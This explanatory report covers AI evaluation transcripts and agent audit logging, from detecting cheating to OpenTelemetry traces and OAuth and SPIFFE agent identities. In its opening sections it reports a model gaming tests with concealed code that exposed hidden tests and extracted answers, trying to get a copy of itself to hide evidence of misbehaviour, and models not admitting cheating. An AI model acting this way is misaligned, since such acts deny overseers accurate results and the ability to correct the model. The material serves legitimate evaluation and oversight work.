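In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating was counted. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's tasks are mostly in software. There are over 100, and they take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

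METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

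How evaluators treat runs in which a model cheats matters a lot. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours and a model attempts it ten times. The model solves it honestly four times, fails three times and passes by cheating three times.

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 4 of 10, or 40% | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
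| Discards the run | 4 of 7, or 57% | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds less than half the time, so its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. Under either of the other rules, it is longer. The grader in the example records seven passes and three failures, and someone who saw only those results would not know that there was a choice of rules to make. The transcripts show which three of the seven passes involved cheating.

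Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model for tasks it might have solved honestly, and cheating that METR fails to detect still counts as success. Discarding the runs that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for answers it found rather than worked out.

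METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It also cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### How evaluators read thousands of transcripts

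A transcript can be as long as a book, so evaluators use software to find the passages worth reading. The simplest method is to search for words. Dubois and colleagues tried this after a model did worse than expected on hacking challenges. In a few transcripts, the model called steps "too dangerous", so the team searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways and some just stop working on the task. Word search works better for fixed messages such as "command not found".

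When a behaviour has no fixed wording, evaluators give the transcript and definitions to a language model and ask it to classify what happened. Dubois and colleagues defined four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to attempt the task. They had the classifier read whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a method in which three models review each transcript. The models receive a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each model identifies the suspicious messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases where the average is at least 5. Human reviewers confirmed every case of successful cheating in the published results.

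According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, reviewers without the intended solution to a hacking challenge often mistook a legitimate discovery for cheating, because designers hide flags in all sorts of places. CAISI also found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but will never see the cases that reviewers miss.

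Classifiers also make mistakes that a human reader wouldn't. Dubois and colleagues saw some of them continue the hacking task instead of grading it. Others report things that aren't in the transcript, which is one reason to make them cite message numbers. Classifiers tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts, and some favour output from models similar to themselves.

Few studies measure how often their classifiers are wrong. These are the available figures:

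| Study | What the classifier looked for | Human-checked cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Broken instructions, AssistantBench | 49 | 87% of flags correct |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Broken instructions, τ-bench | 36 | 94% of flags correct |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Agent checks its own work, CORE-Bench | 31 | 100% of flags correct |
| Dubois and colleagues | Refusals, hacking challenges | 400 | F1 score of 0.998; 99.0% correct across the four categories |

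The first three results measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how many cases the classifier missed, because that would have required reading long transcripts it had not flagged. The samples are also small, so even with 31 correct flags out of 31, the true error rate could be as high as 9 per cent.

The F1 score combines precision with the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and 0.998 is close to perfect. But refusals are among the easier things to recognise, so the score is weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect subtle cheating. Only one researcher labelled the test set. The paper links both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to the result, so it is unclear which model produced it.

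### What transcript analysis misses

Human readers are unlikely to find rare behaviour by sampling. At the 0.3 per cent rate that CAISI found on Cybench, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no successful cheating. They would need to read about 1,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case.

A classifier can read every transcript, but when the behaviour it looks for is rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a classifier catches all 30 but also flags 1 per cent of the honest runs. It will flag about 130 transcripts, and fewer than a quarter of them will be real cases. A team that published the raw count would report more than four times the true rate of cheating.

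It can also be unclear whether an action was cheating. If issue_refund returned an error and P then wrote the payment directly into the simulated database, the answer would depend on whether the instructions had prohibited this. CAISI found that its own instructions had contributed to the behaviour it was investigating. It had never told agents not to look up Cybench walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. After CAISI rewrote the rules, its reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

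An agent that finds the answer does not always use it. In at least two of the AssistantBench cases, the agent came across the official answer and continued the task without using it. A classifier that flagged every visit to the answer page would have counted these cases as cheating.

The model's own account does little to settle such cases. UK AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning and didn't reliably admit to it when asked. The models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

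METR expects this problem to grow. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. But OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model's transcripts contained much less cheating, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing before release can't settle this question, because answering it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

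Outsiders can check these findings only if they can see the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues released all of theirs. The SWE-bench project also publishes logs for its leaderboard entries, so when users discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's version history, they could assess which results this had affected. CAISI also learned from published transcripts that other evaluators ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which CAISI had been allowing. The benchmark's documentation didn't make clear whether to allow it.

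Many transcripts stay private to protect test questions or a company's secrets. The highest rate in CAISI's table comes from a version of CVE-Bench that isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. Kirgis and colleagues favour giving independent evaluators controlled access, with sensitive details removed. If evaluators can't do even that, CAISI suggests they at least publish their test settings and explain how they looked for cheating.

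## How is a deployed agent's tool call written down in a shared format?

Unlike a simulated refund, a real one passes through several programs, often run by different companies, and each writes its own log. An investigator can match those logs far more easily if they use the same field names and share a reference number. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies both for software in general, and one of its working groups is extending them to AI models and agents. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) dates the start of that work to early 2024.

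In OpenTelemetry, a trace records a whole request and a span records one operation within it. Each span has a name, a start and end time, and attributes, which are labelled values such as the name of a tool. A span can also point to a parent, the operation that started it. A reader can follow the parents up from a payment to find the agent that made it and the agent that asked for it.

### Spans and attributes

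Two kinds of span for agents appear in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds others for tools and model calls:

- `create_agent` records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service that hosts agents. The shop may have created P months before the refund, so this span would normally belong to a different trace.
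- `invoke_agent` records one use of an agent. Its kind is CLIENT if the agent runs as a separate service and INTERNAL if it runs inside the program that called it.
- `execute_tool` records one run of a tool.
- `chat` records one call to a language model.

Each attribute has a requirement level. Software that follows the conventions always records a Required attribute, and records a Conditionally Required one when a stated condition holds. It records a Recommended attribute unless there is a good reason not to, and an Opt-In attribute only if the operator turns it on. These were the levels for the main attributes before the conventions moved to a new repository in 2026:

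| Attribute | `create_agent` | `invoke_agent` | `execute_tool` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | Required | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required | Required | Not listed |
| `error.type` | Required after an error | Required after an error | Required after an error |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | Required if applicable | Required if applicable | Not listed |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | Required if the application provides it | Required when available | Not listed |
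| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Not listed | Required when available | Not listed |
| `gen_ai.response.model`, token counts | Not listed | Recommended | Not listed |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Not listed | Not listed | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Not listed | Opt-In | Not listed |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Not listed | Not listed | Opt-In |

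The attributes for `execute_tool` don't include the agent, so only the parent span shows that P called `issue_refund`. If that span is missing, the record shows that some agent issued a refund but not which one. None of the attributes for these spans names Alice or records whether a person approved the call.

A missing `execute_tool` span is weak evidence that a tool didn't run. Many tools run in an application's own code, where automatic recording may miss them, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those spans by hand. Some companies record agent traffic at a gateway between their applications and the model providers. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) points out that a gateway can't record local tool calls that don't pass through it.

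### The refund as a trace

Suppose R and P run as separate services, and the payment server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The refund might then produce eight spans:

| Span | Parent | Name | Kind | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent shop-agent-R` | INTERNAL | R's harness |
| 2 | 1 | `chat model-r` | CLIENT | R's harness |
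| 3 | 1 | `invoke_agent shop-agent-P` | CLIENT | R's harness |
| 4 | 3 | `chat model-p` | CLIENT | P's harness |
| 5 | 3 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | INTERNAL | P's harness |
| 6 | 5 | `tools/call issue_refund` | SERVER | Payment server |
| 7 | 3 | `chat model-p` | CLIENT | P's harness |
| 8 | 1 | `chat model-r` | CLIENT | R's harness |

P's model generates the tool call in span 4, then receives the result and writes a final message in span 7. R's model receives that message in span 8.

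All eight spans share one trace number, which has to travel with the request. W3C's *Trace Context*, a web standard, defines two headers for this purpose: `traceparent`, which has the same format everywhere, and `tracestate`, which has room for data specific to one vendor. When R hands the job to P, R's harness adds this header to its request:

```text
traceparent: 00-7c1e4a90b25d4f3389a6e0d1c4b7f215-0000000000000003-01
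```

DZone lists the header's four parts as a version, a 16-byte trace number, the 8-byte number of the sender's span, and flags. Real span numbers are random, but here they match the table. The flag 01 means R's harness is recording the trace. P's harness reads the header, keeps the trace number and makes span 3 the parent of its own spans.

For the call to the payment server, the trace number goes inside the message. MCP messages can travel over the web or between two programs on one machine, and the second route has no web headers. MCP therefore carries the number in a field named `_meta`, which works on both routes, as OpenObserve explains. P's harness would send:

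```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"order": 1042, "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e4a90b25d4f3389a6e0d1c4b7f215-0000000000000005-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The payment server then records span 6 with span 5 as its parent. Span 6's name follows the pattern Elastic describes, the MCP method followed by the tool.

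SEP-414, an accepted proposal of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, sets the field names. Some libraries already used them, and the project wanted to prevent variants such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which would break the link between the two sides. SEP-414 only documents a convention, although DZone describes the trace number as compulsory in tool calls. Support differs between libraries. In March 2026, Kludex (2026) proposed adding support to MCP's Python library, with spans recorded only if the user sets up OpenTelemetry. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, version 2 of that library passes the trace number on automatically. The Ruby library delivers the fields unchanged, but the developer has to connect them to a tracing system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

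If the payment server ignores `_meta`, its record of the refund starts a new trace with a new number. An investigator would have to match the two records by order number and time, which is harder if P sent the same request twice in one second. Even if the link works, the payment company probably keeps span 6 in its own system. The shop would have seven spans and the payment company one, so the two companies would have to compare records to see the whole refund.

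### What a default trace leaves out

With the default settings, P's harness might record span 5 like this:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e4a90b25d4f3389a6e0d1c4b7f215",
  "span_id": "0000000000000005",
  "parent_span_id": "0000000000000003",
  "name": "execute_tool issue_refund",
  "kind": "INTERNAL",
  "start_time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.210Z",
  "end_time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.655Z",
  "attributes": {
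    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "issue_refund",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_71"
  }
}
```

The request to the payment server contained the order number and the amount, but the span contains neither. OpenTelemetry deliberately omits such content by default for privacy and cost reasons. Under its conventions, software should not capture instructions, messages or outputs unless the operator opts in. The message attributes carry a warning that they are likely to contain personal data, and tool arguments and results carry a similar one.

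If the customer receives 400 euros instead of 40, the default trace is of limited use. It contains one `execute_tool` span for issue_refund, which makes a repeated payment unlikely. The span also shows how long the call took and that no error occurred, but it would look the same after a correct refund because the software doesn't treat a wrong amount as an error. If the shop had turned on recording of tool arguments, the investigator could see whether P's harness requested 40 or 400. The investigator would also need the messages to find out whether Alice, R or P introduced a wrong figure.

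An operator who wants to record the content can put it directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable for testing before release, or wherever the volume is manageable and the storage complies with privacy rules. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and recording a reference on the span. Fewer people then need access to what Alice and the customer wrote. But OpenTelemetry hasn't yet documented a common format for the reference, so a reader from another company may need help finding the content.

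A log may be incomplete even when content recording is turned on. The conventions let software shorten or filter messages, and a shortened message may lack the hidden instruction that caused an incident. Operators of busy systems also commonly keep only a sample of their traces. To allow for this, OpenTelemetry lets a program send the content to separate storage even when the system discards the span.

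### The agent ID is only a label

The attribute `gen_ai.agent.id` is text that the recording software fills in. OpenTelemetry defines it as the agent's unique identifier and gives an example that resembles an OpenAI assistant ID. The conventions don't require a signature or any check that the agent holds a matching credential, so the attribute doesn't prove which agent acted. If a developer copies agent R's configuration to set up agent P and forgets to change the ID, P's refunds will appear under R's ID.

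Other fields have the same weakness. The provider's name is the software's best guess, and OpenTelemetry warns that it may be wrong because many companies offer their models through the same interface as OpenAI. A span may name OpenAI when another company ran the model. The trace number isn't evidence of where a request came from either, since any program that has seen the number can attach it to its own request.

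Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes server platform, proposes sending `user.id`, which identifies the person who delegated authority, and `agent.id`, which identifies the agent, along with the trace. They would travel in W3C Baggage, a companion format to Trace Context for an application's own data. The payment server's record would then include Alice's name or a code that stands for her. But baggage isn't signed, so if a payment company authorised refunds based on baggage alone, any program with access to the server could claim to be P. The identifiers are much better evidence if the server also logs the credential it checked.

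### A standard still in development

For now, two systems can both follow OpenTelemetry and still record the same refund differently. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring software company Datadog, describes the mid-2024 versions as sparse, with nothing for tools or agents. Version 1.37, in 2025, reorganised how messages appear in a trace and replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Before that, according to Greptime (2026), software recorded each message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search. Later versions added support for MCP, document retrieval, and multi-agent workflows.

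OpenTelemetry told developers whose software already used version 1.36 or earlier to keep its existing format by default and offer the new one through a setting, so that existing systems wouldn't break. Groves found that OpenTelemetry's own Python package still used a format derived from version 1.28 unless the user changed that setting. If R's harness uses the old names and P's uses the new ones, a search for `gen_ai.provider.name` will find P's model calls but miss R's. Groves warns that such mismatches produce zeros on a dashboard without an error message.

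OpenTelemetry then moved the conventions to a separate repository (*Moved*), which was created on 5 May 2026 and had 123 open issues by 22 May, according to Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry's pages from before the move mark the conventions "Development", meaning names and rules can still change. Wang, who writes for a company that sells an AI gateway, checked the new repository on 21 August 2026 and found the same label and no official release.

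Some web pages contradict this. In June, Shah (2026) announced in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* that the working group had stabilised the conventions, but the article lists `gen_ai.system` among the specifications, an attribute that OpenTelemetry had already replaced, so Wang's later check is better evidence. Anyone who depends on a particular version should check the repository for its status and any release. Operators should also store the version of the conventions with each trace, because someone reading the trace in five years may otherwise misinterpret a field whose meaning has changed.

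### OpenInference and OCSF

OpenInference is an older set of names for AI traces, used by Arize's monitoring tool Phoenix. It uses OpenTelemetry's spans and trace numbers, so an investigator can still see which span is the parent of which. Its attributes have different names, many of which start with `llm.` instead of `gen_ai.`. In April 2025, Arize's *Tracing For MCP Client Server Applications* announced a library that connects the client and server sides of an MCP call, months before OpenTelemetry had conventions for MCP.

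A program can rename the attributes on the way to storage, and Kube Agentic Networking recommends this for bringing OpenInference data into OpenTelemetry's format. Groves describes the same process in the other direction, where OpenInference's adapters remove the `gen_ai.` names and write their own. The resulting traces are useful only to software that expects OpenInference. Groves's ranking of such tools is his own opinion, and his employer competes with some of their makers, but he gives specific faults that others can check:

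- OpenLIT attaches tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each call a span of its own. A reader then loses the separate start and end time of each call.
- Spring AI uses the right names but sends every value as text, so a token count of 42 arrives as a word and the receiving system has to convert it before adding it up.
- Many companies write their own recording code, and its quality ranges from perfect to unusable.

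Groves recommends inspecting the raw spans, and mentions Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official list.

Security teams often use a different kind of format. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard for describing security events, such as logins, file changes and service calls, so that a team can search alerts from many products together. In OCSF, the refund could be an "API Activity" event, which records the time and operation of a single service call, the actor who made it and the address it came from. OpenTelemetry's trace shows how the refund came about, from R's request to the payment, while OCSF events are better suited to finding everything one account did last week, across systems that may have nothing to do with AI.

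Converting a trace to OCSF can make an unverified agent ID look verified. An OCSF event needs an actor, and `gen_ai.agent.id` is the obvious choice for that field. A security analyst who sees "shop-agent-P" there may assume that P logged in under that name, when P's harness only reported it. It is safer to take the actor from the payment server's record of the credential it checked. The converter can keep the agent ID in a separate field and mark it as unverified.

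### Converting between transcripts and traces

Developers may want to convert between evaluation transcripts and traces. The shop, for example, might want to view test runs in the same dashboard as live refunds, or turn last month's real refunds into test cases. The conventions can represent much of a transcript, including scores. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes for a metric's name, its value, a label such as "pass", and an explanation. OpenTelemetry only records the score, so other software has to do the grading.

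The refund test's Inspect log would convert roughly like this:

| In the Inspect log | In the trace | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model event | `chat` span | Messages, unless the operator opts in |
| Tool event | `execute_tool` span | Arguments and result, unless the operator opts in |
| Sandbox event | No matching generative AI span | The command that actually ran |
| Temperature, seed, token use | Matching attributes | Nothing, if the software records them |
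| Score | Evaluation attributes | The history of changes to the score |
| Expected answer | No matching attribute | The basis for checking the grade |
| Limits on a sample's tokens, time or cost | No matching attribute for the whole run | The reason the agent stopped, if it reached a limit |
| Git commit and package versions | General attributes at best | Details needed to repeat the test |

A converter can save most of the missing items in custom attributes, but other software won't recognise them. Losing the sandbox event matters most for finding faults, because without it the trace would show no sign of the earlier bug that multiplied every amount by ten, even with all content turned on.

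Full content also takes far more space in a trace than in a plain transcript. Each `chat` span can hold the entire history the model received, so early messages are repeated in every later span. If an agent makes 100 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a transcript that lists every message once contains 100,000 tokens, while the inputs on the 100 spans total about 5 million.

Converting in the other direction is harder, because a default trace has no messages, arguments or results to put in the transcript. The converter could show that P called its model, ran issue_refund and called its model again, but a grader couldn't tell whether P refunded the right order. If the shop recorded the content, the converter would have to remove the repeated messages. It would also have to detect where the harness had replaced a long history with a summary, or it might present the summary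 as a user's message.

Even a complete trace of a real refund isn't enough to make a test case. A person has to decide what the right outcome would have been, and the test needs a copy of order 1042 from before the refund, which the trace doesn't contain. Span 6 is also awkward to convert because it came from the payment server, while a transcript follows one agent's run from the harness's side. If the converter drops span 6, the transcript will keep the harness's record of the payment but lose the server's independent one.

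## How does an organisation give its own agents identities?

The payment server records the credential it checks, but that record identifies agent P only if the shop gave P its own credential. If the shop instead gives P Alice's login, which is the quickest way to get P working, the server checks a genuine credential but records P's actions as Alice's.

### Borrowed accounts and long-lived keys

Running an agent under a person's account causes the same problem as sharing a password. According to NIST, many people run agents on their own computers with their own user accounts and permissions. If Alice did this with P, the computer would record P's commands as hers. P could also open any file she can, although it needs only the refund tool. The shop would also struggle to keep a central list of agents run this way.

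An agent can also acquire a password in the middle of a task. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information. This helps keep the agent on track, but an agent could also use it to ask for Alice's password and then impersonate her. MCP's specification warns against requesting sensitive information through elicitation.

API keys tend to keep working after the agents that use them have stopped. An agent may run for a few minutes with a key that is valid for months. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, text files and logs. A detailed log can therefore contain a key that lets its readers act as P.

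People soon grant approval requests by reflex, so the requests don't make up for an agent's weak identity. According to NIST, some AI companies are working on "flight plans", which let a user approve a set of actions in advance. Alice could approve the morning's refunds once, with a limit on each. The shop would then need to log the plan as well as the refunds.

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Several existing standards each provide part of this.

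### SPIFFE names and authenticates running software

Standards groups have mostly treated agents as workloads rather than users, as *AI Identity* (2026) reports. A workload is a piece of software that runs for a specific purpose, such as a payment service. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives each workload a name, and P's might be:

```text
spiffe://shop.example/agents/refund-p
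```

The part after the two slashes, `shop.example`, names the trust domain, a group of systems under the same security policies. The shop chooses the rest of the name. P also receives a credential that contains the full name. The credential can be an X.509 certificate, which websites also use to prove their identity, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of signed data.

Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026), in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, describe how a workload can get its credential without a stored password. For P, the process would be:

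1. When P's harness starts, a helper program on the same machine collects evidence about the software and the machine.
2. The helper sends the evidence to the shop's identity server.
3. The server checks the evidence against its policy and issues a credential in P's name.
4. The helper passes the credential to the harness.

If the credential is a certificate, P proves its identity with a calculation that requires the matching private key. The key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper can't copy it.

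*AIP* (2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production, which is good evidence that it works for ordinary software. There is less evidence that it works for agents. *AI Identity* cites Block, a payments company, as one of the first to show that combining SPIFFE, OAuth and newer workload standards is practical.

P's certificate contains neither Alice's name nor a list of what P may do. Salowey and colleagues warn that a valid credential doesn't entitle a workload to everything in its trust domain, so the payment server needs a separate statement of P's authority.

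### OAuth limits what the agent may do

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to a service. A login server (called an authorization server in OAuth) issues an access token, which the program presents with each request. The token can specify which service should accept it, which actions it permits (its scope) and when it expires. Booth and colleagues note that MCP already uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

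A scope such as "refunds" is still broad, since it would cover any order and any amount. NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows finer permissions. With it, the shop could limit P's token to 40 euros on order 1042.

An ordinary access token may not show that P is acting for someone else. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols. It distinguishes impersonation, where the service that receives the token can't tell P from Alice, from delegation, where P keeps its own identity and represents her. Both can give P the same permissions, so the choice mainly affects the log.

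For the refund, delegation could work like this:

1. Alice signs in, and R receives a token with her as its subject.
2. R exchanges it for a token to use with P. Alice is still the subject, and R is now the actor.
3. P sends this token to the login server, along with its own credential, and asks for a token for the payment server.
4. The login server checks both, decides whether P may act for Alice, and issues the new token.

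P must present its own credential in step 3, because a login server that receives only Alice's token can't record a delegation. P could use its SPIFFE credential, but the method for using SPIFFE to authenticate to an OAuth server was still an IETF draft in November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

If the payment company trusts the shop's login server, P can present a token with these contents:

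```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "iat": 1791191645,
  "exp": 1791191705,
  "sub": "alice@shop.example",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/refund-p",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/assistant-r"
    }
  },
  "cnf": {"jkt": "(fingerprint of P's public key)"}
}
```

The shop's login server (`iss`) issued the token for the payment server (`aud`), and the token is valid for 60 seconds. Alice is the subject (`sub`), the person whose authority P is using. The outer `act` field names P as the current actor, and the inner one names R as an earlier actor. If the payment server copies these names into its log, an investigator can trace the refund from P through R to Alice.

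Nothing in the token shows that P is an AI agent rather than, say, an accounting program. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to classify actors, and proposes a field named `sub_profile` for this purpose.

### Earlier actors are for information only

RFC 8693 requires the payment server to consider only the main fields and the current actor, P, when it decides whether to allow the refund. The server may not refuse the refund because R was involved or approve it because R is trustworthy. R's name is included for people who read the record later.

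The token is also weaker evidence than it looks. The login server signs the whole token, so the payment company can detect if anyone changed R's name afterwards, but R hasn't signed any of it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that such a token gives no cryptographic proof of the path the job took. An attacker who controlled the login server could add R to a refund that R had never handled.

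Jones and colleagues also make it optional for the login server to name the actors, so two companies could both use token exchange and only one might have P's name in its logs.

Token exchange doesn't link the old token to the new one either. If the shop cancels Alice's access just after P receives its token, the new token may keep working until it expires. A lifetime of one minute limits the damage, but a long job would then need many tokens. The log should record each exchange, or an investigator may not be able to connect a later token to Alice's original request.

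### Protection against stolen tokens

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An attacker who copies P's token from a log or a network message can use it until it expires, and the payment server will record the attacker's requests under P's name.

Proof-of-possession ties a token to a key. In the example, `cnf` contains a fingerprint of P's public key. P signs a short message for each request with the matching private key, and the payment server checks the signature. NIST recommends a version called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which prevents many kinds of token theft. DPoP doesn't help if an attacker takes over P's harness, because the harness can use the key. It also doesn't stop a prompt injection, where P itself makes the harmful request.

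Logs should contain the names from a token but not a usable copy of it. Salowey and colleagues forbid systems to log bearer tokens, passwords or private keys in readable form. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) suggests two safe alternatives for transaction tokens, which are designed for requests that pass through several services. A service can log a hash, a short code calculated from the token, and match it with the issuer's records. It can also log the token's contents without the signature, as long as it protects any personal data.

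### Creating and removing identities

When the shop retires P, it has to remove P's access to every system. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard interface for creating, updating and deleting accounts across systems. It doesn't authenticate anyone or determine what they may do, but Booth and colleagues consider it a possible way to manage agent identities. Without something like it, P's account at the payment company could remain active for years after the shop retired P.

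*AI Identity* describes the work of the Non-Human Identity Management Group, which argues that every such identity also needs an entry in an authoritative register and a named owner. The shop should keep that entry after it deletes the account, because an investigator who finds "refund-p" in an old log will need to know which team ran it. The shop also shouldn't give the same name to a different agent in the meantime.

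### Transaction Tokens and WIMSE for longer chains

Transaction Tokens preserve the details of a request as it passes from one service to the next. The current version is a draft from July 2026. A central service issues a short-lived, signed token at the start of a transaction, and each later service passes it on unchanged. These are its main fields:

| Field | Contents | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
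| `txn` | Unique transaction number | The same number in every service's log |
| `sub` | Person or workload behind the request | Alice |
| `scope` | Purpose of the transaction | Issue a refund |
| `tctx` | Details that must not change | Order 1042, 40 euros |
| `rctx` | Circumstances of the request | Alice's network address |
| `req_wl` | Workload that asked for the token | The shop's staff website |

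Suppose P sends refunds through the shop's accounts system. If P requests 400 euros, the accounts system can compare that with the 40 in `tctx` and reject the request. This works well if Alice typed the amount into a form. If she wrote a chat message, a model may have to extract the amount before the central service issues the token, and the token would then include any mistake the model made.

The transaction number can also prevent a double refund, because a service can store recent numbers and reject repeats. Tulshibagwale and colleagues caution that this is harder when several copies of the service run at once without shared memory.

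A Transaction Token doesn't authenticate the service that presents it, so P still needs its own credential. The basic token also doesn't list every agent that handled the request. If the central service replaces a token, it must preserve the chain of workloads that requested tokens, but the draft doesn't define how. An extension proposed at the IETF would add a field named `agentic_ctx` for information about a chain of agents. It would also make an agent the token's subject when the agent acts independently.

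The token is valid only within one trust domain, so the shop can't forward it to the payment company. The IETF's *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (2026) proposes a way to carry the context to a partner without exposing the shop's internal credentials.

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing the wider architecture. Its July 2026 draft, by Salowey and colleagues, treats an AI agent as a workload that acts for a person or service. An agent that hands a job to another must again restrict the authority it passes on and bind it to the recipient, so that R can't accidentally pass all of Alice's permissions to P. Agents must also distinguish actions they take independently from those they take for someone, for example by using a separate identity.

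These rules are awkward to combine with Transaction Tokens because WIMSE calls for a new restriction at every handover between agents, while a Transaction Token normally stays unchanged. The central service can issue a narrower replacement, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that replacements may defeat the purpose of the token.

WIMSE's draft also requires a record of every authenticated request, including those the service refuses. The record may include the time, the source and target workloads, the authentication method, the decision and any delegation. If P reaches the payment server through a gateway, the log should contain both the gateway's identity and P's. Otherwise an investigator could conclude that the gateway made the refund.

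*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the critics of RFC 8693 revised in June 2026, proposes six profiles for recording a chain of actors. The profiles differ in how much they disclose. A shop might give its own auditors the full chain but show the payment company only P. This proposal, Transaction Tokens and WIMSE are all still Internet-Drafts, working documents that can change or expire, so an organisation that adopts any of them now may have to change its log format later.

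### What should an identity belong to?

The name "refund-p" could refer to a model, a product, one running copy or a job. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Salowey and colleagues let an identifier represent a logical workload, a service or a single running copy, and require the recipient to follow the issuer's definition. The payment company therefore can't tell from the name alone whether two refunds by "refund-p" came from the same running copy.

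| Identity belongs to | Advantage for an investigator | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Shows which incidents involve the same model | Thousands of unrelated agents may share it |
| Harness version | Shows which software and settings were in use | Changes with every update |
| Running instance | Separates one copy from another | May exist for less than a second |
| Task | Connects all actions in one job, and access can end with it | Doesn't connect an agent's jobs over time |
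| Operator | Shows who is responsible | Can't separate P from R |

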